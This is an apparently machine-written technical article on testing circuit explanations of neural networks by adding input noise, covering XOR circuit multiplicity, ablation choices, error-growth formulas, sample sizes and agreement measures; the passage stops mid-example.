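# Testing circuit explanations of neural networks with input noise

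## What a circuit explanation claims and why one tests it with noise

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Much of their work consists of circuit explanations, which attribute a behaviour of the network to a small part of it, called the circuit, and treat the rest as having little to do with that behaviour. Researchers have proposed circuits for networks that compute logic gates, for image classifiers, and for language models that fill in the right name at the end of a sentence. These explanations may be wrong, and one way to test them is to add random noise to the inputs and see whether the circuit alone and the full network still give the same outputs as the noise increases.

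### The network, the circuit and everything else

A neural network is a graph whose nodes are units, often called neurons, and whose edges are connections with weights set by training. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, sums the results, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer.

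Suppose a network has learned XOR, the logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The network's last unit produces a raw number, the logit, which a squashing function can turn into a probability. A positive logit means an output bit of 1 and a negative logit means 0, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the logit is zero. XOR specifies outputs for only four inputs, the corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), but the network also produces a logit for any other pair of real numbers, such as (0.7, 0.3). Its decision boundary must run somewhere between the corners, but XOR's truth table does not determine where.

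A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require only that it contain at least one path from an input to an output. A circuit is defined by a node mask, which lists the units it keeps, and an edge mask, which lists the connections it keeps among them. Two circuits can therefore have the same units but different connections.

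To run a circuit alone, an experimenter has to replace the activations outside it. This step is called ablation, and the usual replacements are zero, an average over some dataset, or the values the same units take on other inputs. Once the replacement is fixed, the circuit is a function that takes the same inputs as the full model and produces the same type of output, so one can compare the two directly.

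The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and tested the model on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the twelve activations to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%. Replacing them with their values from other capital questions left the margin almost unchanged. The activations hardly vary from question to question, so zeroing them removes a constant on which the model depends, and there is no sign that it removes information about any particular capital. Yavuz disabled neurons inside a working model, but anyone who isolates a circuit must make the same choice for everything outside it.

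Researchers usually want a circuit to meet two conditions, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls necessity and sufficiency. Necessity means that removing the circuit damages the behaviour, and sufficiency means that the circuit alone reproduces it. The noise test concerns sufficiency.

### Agreement over a domain

A circuit is observationally faithful to a model over a domain D (a set of inputs) if the two give the same output for every input in D. It is called "observational" because it compares only inputs and outputs, not the computation between them.

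The claim that a circuit reproduces a model has a definite meaning only if it specifies the input domain. A circuit that is faithful over a domain is also faithful over every smaller domain inside it, but the converse does not hold. For XOR, specifying only the four corners leaves open whether the circuit matches the model at other inputs, as two invented functions show. Suppose the model's logit is M(x₁, x₂) = −(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂), and one of its circuits, run alone, computes C(x₁, x₂) = 2|x₁ − x₂| − 1.

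| Input | Model's logit | Model's bit | Circuit's logit | Circuit's bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | +0.16 | 1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0) | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

The model and the circuit produce the same bits and logits at the corners, so even the finest measure of agreement would show no difference there. But the model's decision boundary is a cross, made of the lines x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ½, while the circuit's is a pair of parallel diagonals. They give opposite outputs at (0.7, 0.3), a point that moderate noise can reach from the corner (1, 0).

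### Eighty-five circuits that all compute XOR

Papers on circuits tend to be written as if such pairs were rare in networks trained in practice. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit" from well-known papers. These phrases imply that there is exactly one circuit to find, but none of the papers states that assumption. Méloux and colleagues then tested it in a setting where finding circuits requires no guesswork.

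Their network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. That makes eighteen connections, and so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways of keeping or dropping them, few enough to try them all. The group trained the network until it computed XOR perfectly, listed every circuit, and ran XOR validation data through each one as if it were a standalone network, with all other units and connections removed. They scored each circuit by its circuit error:

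circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs on which circuit and model agree) / (number of inputs)

A circuit with an error of zero counts as perfect. They found 85 of them.

A circuit is only half of an explanation in their sense, because it shows where the computation happens but not what the algorithm is. So for each perfect circuit they searched layer by layer for every way to read each unit as a logic gate. A table for another XOR network of the same size shows how one unit can have two readings. In one of that network's circuits, a unit in the first hidden layer is a NAND gate if its activations are split into "0" and "1" at −0.003, and a NOR gate if they are split at 0.321. Both splits fit the data, and the later units can be read in ways that match either one. That circuit alone has 24 consistent readings. In the original network, the 85 circuits have 535.8 readings each on average, which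 gives 45,543 complete explanations of how a network with six hidden units computes XOR. If anything, the method undercounts, because it never considers a gate spread over several units.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for where in the network each might be implemented. They required that changes to the neurons have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. This did not identify a single explanation, because 159 placements met the requirement perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

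The group repeated the search on many networks, for several logic gates, with hidden layers from two to five units wide. The median number of explanations in the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as width increased. These figures count pairs of a circuit and a reading rather than circuits alone, and they are lower bounds because the group searched only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. A follow-up on small Boolean networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found that wider hidden layers bring more equivalent circuits, and that training methods which push a network towards sparsity are only weakly linked to uniqueness.

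For a less artificial case, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Enumerating all of its circuits is infeasible, so they searched only the last few layers, which are three units wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it, so the full network has at least that many; otherwise it has none.

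Different circuits in the same model can compute the same function. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and x₂⊕x₂, where ⊕ stands for XOR, and the model outputs the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x₂. The first component alone also gives x₂, as do the second and fourth together, since x₁⊕x₁⊕x₂ = x₂. These two circuits share no component, yet both agree with the model on every Boolean input. One could prefer the smaller, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that size can decide such cases in general. A candidate with one extra node may describe an entirely different computation, and it seems odd to reject it just for that node.

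Simple counting also gives a reason to expect ties. When the test data are the four clean corners, a comparison of output bits has at most 2⁴ = 16 possible results, which is far too few to rank a quarter of a million candidates.

The evidence from language models so far suggests that toy networks are not special in this respect. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to" with the right name. Their search penalised overlap with any circuit already found. It returned two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with 96 edges in common, about 4% of their union. Each circuit scored 100% when run with everything else set to zero. The score is lenient because it measures only whether the right name gets a higher probability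 than the wrong one, so two circuits could pass with very different outputs. Yavuz, for a different task, tried all 4,096 subsets of twelve selected neurons in each of three small language models. When overwriting all twelve neurons flipped the model's answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could often each flip it too. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Yavuz's result shows that separate subsets can change an answer, but not that either subset can reproduce the model's behaviour on its own.

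Papers disagree about what this multiplicity means. Some of it may be real redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to work on Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* measured the function of its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. The disagreement matters for noise tests because noise may well distinguish two circuits that agree only on the clean data, but it cannot distinguish two that compute the same function on every input the noise can produce.

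Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that perhaps nobody needs a unique explanation, which would make their own result much less troubling. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is useful if it lets people predict or control what the model does, and several incompatible explanations can do that equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions. The reply is fair, but circuits still need testing on wider inputs. The 85 circuits are known to agree with the model only on XOR data, whereas the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment. Anyone who uses a circuit for prediction therefore still has to check which inputs its predictions hold for.

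Adding noise to inputs is a natural first way to test a circuit. A noisy copy of the input (1, 0) is close enough to the original that a defender of the circuit can hardly dismiss it as irrelevant. It needs no label, because the circuit is compared with the model's own output, which is defined for every input. The experimenter can also increase the noise gradually. The reasoning behind this test predates the work on circuits. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it, and that a stable simplified model could then stand in for the complex one in that neighbourhood. Hadad and colleagues raised the corresponding concern that a circuit that matches the model at any finite set of points may stop matching after a small change to the input.

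### Three things called robustness

People call this a robustness test, but the literature also uses "robustness" for two other properties. A circuit is robust to input noise if, once chosen, it keeps matching the model's behavior as noise changes the inputs. A discovery method is robust if it returns the same circuit when it searches with different data. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when its input changes slightly.

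The invented model and circuit in the table show how all three can differ. Both give 1 at (1, 0). If noise moves the input to (0.7, 0.3), the model still gives 1, so it is robust to this disturbance, but the circuit gives 0 and no longer matches the model. If a larger disturbance moves the input from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0), the model changes its answer to 0, so it is not robust to that disturbance. The circuit also changes to 0 and has the same logit as the model, so it still explains the model accurately at that point.

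Suppose a search for perfect circuits uses the four corners as its data and accepts this circuit. If (0.7, 0.3) is added to the data, the search rejects the circuit and may return another, although the model and the original circuit are unchanged. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study how stable the search result is under such changes to the data. Their method guarantees, with high confidence, that its decisions to include or exclude a component will survive a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in the dataset. They distinguish this problem from Hadad and colleagues' work on a fixed circuit under changes to the input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the same instability as the variance of an estimator.

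The robustness that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured is closer to the stability of a search than to the noise test, even though some of their experiments used Gaussian noise, because they produced a new explanation for every input. In one case, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the classifier's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of which pixels mattered was remarkably different. A noise test on a circuit keeps the masks and the ablation fixed and changes only the input.

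The test measures how well the circuit tracks the model, which is easy to confuse with how well it does the task. If noise pushes an input to a place where the model gets XOR wrong and the circuit gets it right, the test counts the disagreement against the circuit, because the circuit was offered as an explanation of the model, including its mistakes.

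## Choosing the noise and predicting how disagreement grows with it

To run the test, the experimenter picks an anchor input x, such as the corner (1, 0), and draws a noise vector ε whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The experimenter then runs both the full model and the circuit on x + ε and records the two logits. After hundreds or thousands of draws, the experimenter raises σ and repeats the process. Most of the mistakes that can occur come from the choices around this procedure, which the experimenter has to make before the first draw.

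### Setting up the test

The first choice is the anchors, because they determine which inputs the result covers. For XOR, the four corners are the obvious set. In larger tasks, the anchors should be inputs that were not used to find the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts for the search methods, then scored the circuits they found in language models on 100 other prompts and checked them on 100 more. XOR has only four clean inputs, so the unseen inputs have to come from adding noise.

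The circuit and the model must receive the same noisy input. With separate draws of noise, even a circuit that copied the model perfectly would appear to disagree with it. For example, the invented model of the previous section, M(x₁, x₂) = −(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂), has slopes of 2 and −2 at the corner (1, 0). At σ = 0.1, two independent draws there would make the logits of the model and its perfect copy differ by about 0.40 (root mean square). With a shared draw, the difference is zero. Rival circuits should also share the draws, because otherwise one of them may get an easier set of inputs.

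It is better to sweep σ upwards from zero than to test a single value, because the ranking of two circuits can reverse at larger σ. One can draw a set of standard Gaussian vectors z once and use ε = σz at every level, so that differences between random samples don't make the curve of disagreement against σ jagged.

The experimenter should also state the ablation and keep it the same for the whole sweep. If the ablation replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations, and those averages are recomputed at each noise level, the circuit is a different function at σ = 0.3 than at σ = 0.1. The curve then mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of the changed ablation. Hadad and colleagues avoid this by including a fixed vector of replacement values in their definition of agreement over a region.

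In language models, a circuit's measured faithfulness can depend heavily on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-evaluated the best-known circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. When Miller and colleagues ablated single edges instead of whole nodes, the scores rose substantially, and one edge-level version had a median well above 100%. Replacing activations with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.

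Some of these choices have a right answer. If an explanation lists edges, for example, the test should ablate edges. Others, such as what to replace an activation with, have no right answer, because whether an edge belongs to the circuit can depend on them. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled to output the proportion of x's it has read so far. One of its edges matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input preserves the positions, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Replacing it with zero removes the positions, so the circuit needs the edge.

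The choice of ablation can also change which of two circuits scores better. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits, scoring each circuit by how closely its output distribution matched the model's. They then counted the pairs in which the better-scoring circuit did worse on unseen prompts. In their Greater-Than task, a language model has to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1673 to the year 16" with a later year. On this task, the scores reversed the ranking in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts and in 53.4%, about chance level, when they were zeros.

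That figure needs two caveats. Greater-Than is the only task in which the unseen prompts tested whether the year was right rather than whether the circuit matched the model. Geng and colleagues also always ran the unseen prompts with activations from other prompts, so it is unsurprising that scores computed the same way agreed with them best. But on an acronym-completion task, where the model's own answers were the standard, the share still rose from 7.8% to 33.8%. Zeros are not always the worst choice, either. When Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit for indirect-object identification with altered versions of it, ablating with averages reversed 33.9% of the pairs, while ablating with zeros reversed only 3.9%. So rankings depend on the ablation, although nobody can say which ablation is best in general.

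When the test takes activations from other inputs, the choice of those inputs is a second random draw, which should also be the same for every candidate circuit. For each test prompt, Geng and colleagues used three donor prompts, the same three for every circuit.

### Agreement with the model or with the rule

The test compares the circuit with the model, mistakes included, rather than with the ideal rule, even though a circuit sometimes does better at the task than the model it comes from. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) explains that some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) push the output away from the right answer, and a circuit can leave them out. Such a circuit is still a worse copy of the model. With binary outputs, if the model gets XOR wrong on 6% of the noisy draws, a flawless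 XOR circuit has a disagreement rate of exactly 6%.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, splits faithfulness in two for this reason. It starts from a ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference between two answers, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. One of its scores is the area under f as the circuit grows, so that more is better. The other is the area between f and 1, so that zero is best. A circuit with f = 1.2 improves the first of these and worsens the other. *MIB* treats both as legitimate goals, and for somebody who wants to know which parts help a model perform, the plain area may well be the right one. An explanation of what the model does needs the distance from 1.

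Even a faithfulness formula that includes the model can compare only task performance. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) computes faithfulness as 1 − |F(M) − F(C)|/F(M), where F(M) and F(C) are the model's and the circuit's performance on the task. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, but they get different questions wrong. The formula gives 100%, although the model and the circuit disagree on 20 questions.

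### Separate anchors and random controls

Each anchor should have its own curve, because averaging over anchors can hide large differences between them. In the invented pair, the circuit computes 2|x₁ − x₂| − 1. Near (1, 0), the circuit's logit minus the model's is exactly 4ab, where a and b are the noise in the two coordinates, and at σ = 0.1 the root mean square of this difference is 0.04. Near (0, 0) it is about 0.39, ten times as large, because |x₁ − x₂| has a crease through that corner and the model is smooth there. The other two corners repeat these values. Pooling all four gives 0.28, which matches none of them. Comparing output bits would reveal hardly any of this, because at σ = 0.1 the bits agree in more than 99.9% of draws at every corner.

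Miller and colleagues found the same kind of spread in a real circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when a ratio's denominator is close to zero. Scores were also systematically higher for sentences that named the two people in one order than in the other. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contains a similar warning about aggregate scores.

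A disagreement rate of 3% is hard to interpret without knowing the rates for other circuits of the same size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They build each random circuit by taking random walks from the model's input to its output, adding paths until the circuit has the required number of edges. They draw 100 such circuits and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. The null hypothesis is that the candidate beats a random circuit less than 90% of the time. They use a binomial test at the 5% level, so the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100 circuits to reject it.

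Good circuits easily beat random ones. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), random edge sets of the same size fell 86 to 94 percentage points short of the discovered circuits across four models. Shi and colleagues report that the published circuits for Greater-Than and indirect-object identification beat even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But when they tested instead whether circuit and model were equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, all four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers failed. Only two circuits known in advance, from transformers compiled by hand, passed. The random control detects an explanation that is no better than chance, but a circuit can pass it and still be a rather poor copy of the model.

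The XOR network requires no sampling, because the complete list of 262,144 selections contains every circuit of a given size (48,620 of them keep exactly nine of the eighteen connections). However, a random selection may output 0 whatever its input, and such a dead circuit matches the model on every draw near (1, 1) for which the model also outputs 0. The controls therefore also need a separate curve for each anchor. It also seems sensible to add a stricter control group of same-size circuits that already pass on the clean corners, because those are the circuits that the noise is supposed to separate.

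### What counts as small noise

For XOR the natural unit of noise is the distance from a corner to the nearest boundary. Suppose the ideal rule reads a coordinate as 1 when it exceeds ½ and as 0 otherwise. Each coordinate of a corner is then ½ away from the line where its bit changes, and noise carries it across with probability p = Φ(−0.5/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The XOR of the two bits changes only if exactly one coordinate crosses, since two crossings cancel out. So the noise changes the ideal label with probability

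2p(1 − p).

At σ = 0.2, about 1.2% of noisy inputs have a different correct answer from the clean input. At σ = 0.5, 27% do. Disagreement on those inputs is evidence about the wider input plane rather than the neighbourhood of the corner. That may be worth knowing, but it supports a different claim. The trained model's boundary may also be closer to a corner than ½ or further away, so a careful experimenter would measure that distance as well.

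The same σ produces a longer noise vector in higher dimensions. For an input with n dimensions, the squared length of the noise vector is a sum of n squares that each average σ², so its length is close to σ√n. At σ = 0.1, this length is about 0.14 for the XOR network and 2.8 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, on a scale where an entirely white image has length 28. But the noise in any one fixed direction still has standard deviation 0.1. For the digit, the noise is spread over hundreds of directions, and the circuit and the model may respond differently in only a few of them.

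Many of those directions also lead away from anything that looks like data. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, start from the common hypothesis that real data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. If so, Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to the surface with high probability, and the noisy inputs are unlikely or uninformative. They studied noise as an aid to training, but their remedies can also be used in circuit tests. One can remove the perpendicular part of the noise, or go further and move the input along the curved surface itself. A test with this kind of noise would miss any disagreement off the surface. That is an advantage if the circuit is supposed to explain the model only on natural inputs, but a drawback if it is supposed to explain the model on all inputs nearby. This choice does not arise for XOR,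 because its corners do not form a surface.

### How disagreement grows near an anchor

A little calculus predicts the first part of the curve. Let d be the circuit's logit minus the model's logit, as a function of the input. For small noise, a Taylor expansion around the anchor gives

d(x + ε) ≈ d + ∇d·ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where ∇d is the gradient of d, H is its matrix of second derivatives, and everything on the right refers to the anchor. Squaring this and keeping terms up to second order in the noise leads to

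d(x + ε)² ≈ d² + 2d(∇d·ε) + (∇d·ε)² + d εᵀHε.

Now average over the noise. The term that is linear in ε vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The coordinates are independent with variance σ², so (∇d·ε)² averages σ²|∇d|², and εᵀHε averages σ² times the sum of the diagonal of H, which is the Laplacian Δd. Hence

mean squared logit error ≈ d² + σ²(|∇d|² + dΔd).

The term d² is the disagreement already present at the clean anchor, which can be nonzero even for a circuit with perfect bits. The term |∇d|² measures how differently the two logits respond to a small change in the input. If the logits agree at the anchor, only this term remains, and the root mean square error grows in proportion to σ. The last term combines the existing disagreement with its curvature and can be negative. For example, if d(x) = 1 − x² and the anchor is x = 0, the mean squared error is 1 − 2σ² + 3σ⁴, which at first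 falls as the noise grows. A dip in the curve is therefore not evidence that the circuit explains noisy inputs better than clean ones.

The formula comes from the theory of training with noisy inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded a network's squared error in this way to show that such noise acts like a penalty on steep slopes. In his setting the target stays fixed while the input changes. Here the model's logit changes as well, so the derivatives are those of the difference. Bishop includes an additional factor of ½ on the curvature term, and Jacobsen and colleagues repeat it, but the direct expansion does not produce one. For example, with d(x) = x² at x = 1, the exact answer is 1 + 6σ² + 3σ⁴. The formula above gives the correct σ² coefficient of 6, while the version with the extra ½ gives 5. This does not change their conclusions,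 because the curvature term vanishes once the network fits its targets. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) gives the result in a general form, in which noise adds to the expected cost a multiple of the trace of the cost's second-derivative matrix. Using d² as the cost and σ²/2 as the multiple gives the formula above.

Plotting the mean squared error against σ² instead of σ shows where the approximation holds. While it holds, the points lie on a straight line with intercept d² and slope |∇d|² + dΔd. Where the points bend away from that line, the error depends on more than the value, gradient and Laplacian of d at the anchor. In the invented pair, d = 4ab near (1, 0), so all three are zero there. The approximation therefore predicts a flat line at zero, but the actual error is 16σ⁴.

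The formula concerns the average draw. For the worst one there is a bound: if the input moves by at most r, then

|d(x + ε)| ≤ |d| + Lr,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of d in that ball, the smallest number such that moving the input by any distance s changes d by at most Ls. In words, the disagreement cannot exceed what was there at the start plus the steepest possible change over the whole distance. For the invented pair at (1, 0) with r = 0.3, L is 1.2 and the bound is 0.36. The largest actual disagreement in the ball is 0.18, so the bound is twice too high, because d is that steep only at the edge of the ball. Gaussian noise has no outer limit, so a ball never covers all of it. In two dimensions the share outside is exp(−r²/2σ²), which is 1.1% at r = 3σ.

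In high dimensions, the worst-case disagreement is much larger than the average. Suppose d is linear around a 784-pixel image, with slope |∇d|. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 2.8 and moves d by about 0.1|∇d|. A push of the same length along the gradient would move d by 2.8|∇d|, or 28 times as much. A circuit can therefore match the network closely under random noise and still disagree badly on nearby inputs that random draws almost never hit. Bounding these disagreements requires either L, which is hard to compute for a real network (multiplying bounds for the separate layers usually gives a number too large to be useful), or a verifier that bounds d over the region directly, as Hadad and colleagues do.

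### A path that stays off near the corners

Both results depend on how d behaves near the anchor, where a difference between a ReLU network and a circuit can have no effect. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a model contains a path that adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) to its logit, and a circuit omits this path but is otherwise identical to the model. At the corners, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so the path contributes nothing. Any search that scores circuits on the clean inputs and prefers small circuits will drop the path.

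At (1, 1) the difference d and all its derivatives are zero, so the growth formula predicts perfect agreement at every noise level. But the path switches on when the noise in the two coordinates adds up to more than 1. That sum is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√2, so this happens with probability Φ(−1/(σ√2)).

| σ | Noise changes the ideal label | Omitted path switches on, from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
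| 0.1 | below 0.0001% | practically never |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 7.9% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 24% |

When the path is on at σ = 0.5, it adds 0.32 to the model's logit on average. This may not change the output bit, depending on how far the logit was from zero, so comparing bits might miss the path even when it is on. At the same σ, the path switches on in 7.9% of draws from (1, 1). The other corners are further from the line x₁ + x₂ = 3, and the rate from (1, 0) is only 0.2%. Across all four corners, the rate is 2.1%.

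A defender of the circuit can point out that, at every noise level in the table, a draw is more likely to change the ideal label than to switch on the omitted path. Noise strong enough to switch on the path regularly therefore no longer tests the model's behaviour on the clean input. This is a good defence of the claim that the circuit explains the model near the corners, but not of the claim that the circuit is what the model computes. The Lipschitz bound gives the boundary between the two claims precisely. The line where the path switches on is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 from (1, 1). In any smaller ball around that point, the Lipschitz constant L is zero and the circuit and model agree exactly, while in a larger ball L jumps to √2.

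A tanh unit is harder to hide in this way because its output, the hyperbolic tangent of its input, has a nonzero slope everywhere. An omitted tanh path therefore gives d some slope even at the corners, unless the weights happen to cancel, so its effect appears in the growth formula in principle. The slope may still be too small to notice.

### Far from the data

Very large noise tests something different again, and the result depends heavily on the type of unit. A tanh unit's output lies between −1 and 1. As the model's input moves away from an anchor in a straight line, each first-layer tanh unit's output settles near one end of that range, or stays constant if the unit's own input doesn't change along the line. The later layers then receive constants, and the logit stops changing. The same happens in the circuit, so the difference between the two logits also levels off. This difference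 can settle at any value, including one where the model and circuit give opposite bits.

A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line outward from any input eventually stays in one of them. From there on, the model's logit and the circuit's logit both change at constant rates. Unless the rates are equal, the difference between the logits grows linearly with distance, without limit. With the omitted path, the difference at distance t from (1, 1) along the diagonal is √2·t − 1 once t passes 0.71, or about 13 at t = 10.

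A flat tail on the error curve of a tanh network is therefore not evidence of a good explanation, and a rising tail in a ReLU network is not much evidence of a bad one, because both follow from the choice of unit. In a ReLU network the model's own logit usually grows too, so a gap of 13 may be small by comparison. When the noise is large, the sign of a logit generally depends only on the direction of the noise, so the share of matching bits tends to level off in both kinds of network. Comparing large-noise results between a tanh network and a ReLU network makes little sense without allowing for the effects of the unit.

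### How many draws

If n draws around an anchor produce no disagreements, the true disagreement rate q may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no disagreements is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Seeing no disagreements in 300 draws is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, and seeing none in 1,000 draws with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

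At σ = 0.2, the omitted path switches on in 0.02% of draws from (1, 1), so an experimenter who takes 1,000 draws has only an 18% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 15,000 draws at σ = 0.2, but only 37 at σ = 0.5. Measuring the logit error instead of the bits does not help, because in the other 82% of 1,000-draw experiments at σ = 0.2, every recorded error is exactly zero. The bound limits how often disagreements occur, but not how large they are.

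When disagreements do occur, using the same noise draws for every circuit makes small differences between circuits easier to detect. Suppose one circuit disagrees with the model on 50 of 1,000 draws and another on 60. With separate draws for each circuit, the difference of one percentage point is about as large as its standard error, so it is not good evidence that the first circuit is better. Now suppose the draws were shared, and the second circuit failed on the same 50 and on 10 more. Only those 10 draws distinguish the circuits, and if the circuits were equally good, all 10 would count against the same one by chance about once in 500 times.

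Each bound holds for one circuit at one anchor and one noise level. Somebody who tests all 85 perfect XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found, and then reports one with no disagreements, has had 85 chances to get that result by luck. Dividing the 5% error probability by 85 restores the guarantee and raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.4/n. Testing each circuit at four anchors and five noise levels raises it to 10.4/n, so finding no disagreements in 1,000 draws for each combination of circuit, anchor and noise level rules out only disagreement rates above about 1%.

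## Choosing the measure of agreement

After a thousand draws, the experimenter has a thousand pairs of logits, m from the full model and c from the circuit, and must reduce them to a score. Every score discards some information, and two reasonable scores can rank the same two circuits in opposite orders. The experimenter should therefore choose a score based on what the circuit is supposed to explain.

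### Five measures

Bit agreement is the share of draws on which m and c have the same sign. It suits a claim about decisions, such as "near this corner, the circuit gives the model's answer". It does not change if c is always ten times m, or if every c is off by too little to change its sign. Far from the decision boundary, even a circuit that always outputs −3 can get a high score.

Logit error is the root mean square difference,

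logit error = √(mean of (c − m)²),

and it suits a claim about the size of the output. The average hides how the errors are distributed: a circuit that is off by 10 on 1% of draws and exact on the rest has a logit error of 1, and so does a circuit that is off by 1 every time. Logit error also counts a gap of 3 the same wherever it occurs. Between logits of 5 and 8, that gap moves the probability of a 1 only from 99.3% to 99.97%. Between 0 and 3, it moves the probability from 50% to 95%.

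The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares the probabilities instead. If p is the model's probability of a 1 and q is the circuit's, then

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

averaged over the draws. It is zero when p = q, and it grows when the circuit gives a low probability to something the model considers likely. It is not symmetric, so one has to state which distribution comes first (here, as in most circuit papers, the model's). For the two gaps of 3 above, KL is 0.014 and 0.86. This makes it a good measure for claims about confidence, but it barely registers differences between two logits that are both far from zero on the same side. When the circuit is confidently wrong, on the other hand, one draw can dominate the average. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which used KL to measure how much a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning, found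 the values unstable once training had made the answers nearly deterministic.

Co-movement is the extent to which the circuit's logit changes when the model's does. One way to measure it is to compute the correlation between c and m over the draws around one anchor, and the slope of the line that best predicts c from m. The correlation shows how reliably the two logits move together, and the slope shows how much the circuit's logit changes per unit change in the model's. Adding a constant to c affects neither, and multiplying c by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. Co-movement suits a claim about which features of the input drive the output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the same idea to replacement models, in which researchers swap parts of a network for more readable ones. It requires that perturbing the replacement have the same effect as perturbing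 the original. Correlation becomes unreliable where the model's logit hardly moves, because it then depends on differences too small to matter.

Maximum error is the largest |c − m| over a stated region, and it suits a claim that the circuit is never off by more than some tolerance. It doesn't measure how often the circuit comes close to that error. Random draws give only a lower bound on it, and the bound rises with the number of draws, so a sampled maximum means little without that number. If c − m is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.85, the largest |c − m| in 100 draws is typically about 2.3, and in 10,000 draws about 3.4.

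### Two circuits at the corner (0,0)

An invented example shows how these measures come apart. Let a and b be the noise in the two coordinates, and suppose that near (0,0) all logits are linear in them:

- the model gives −3 + 6a + 6b
- circuit A gives −2.5 + 5a + 5b
- circuit B gives −3 + 12a

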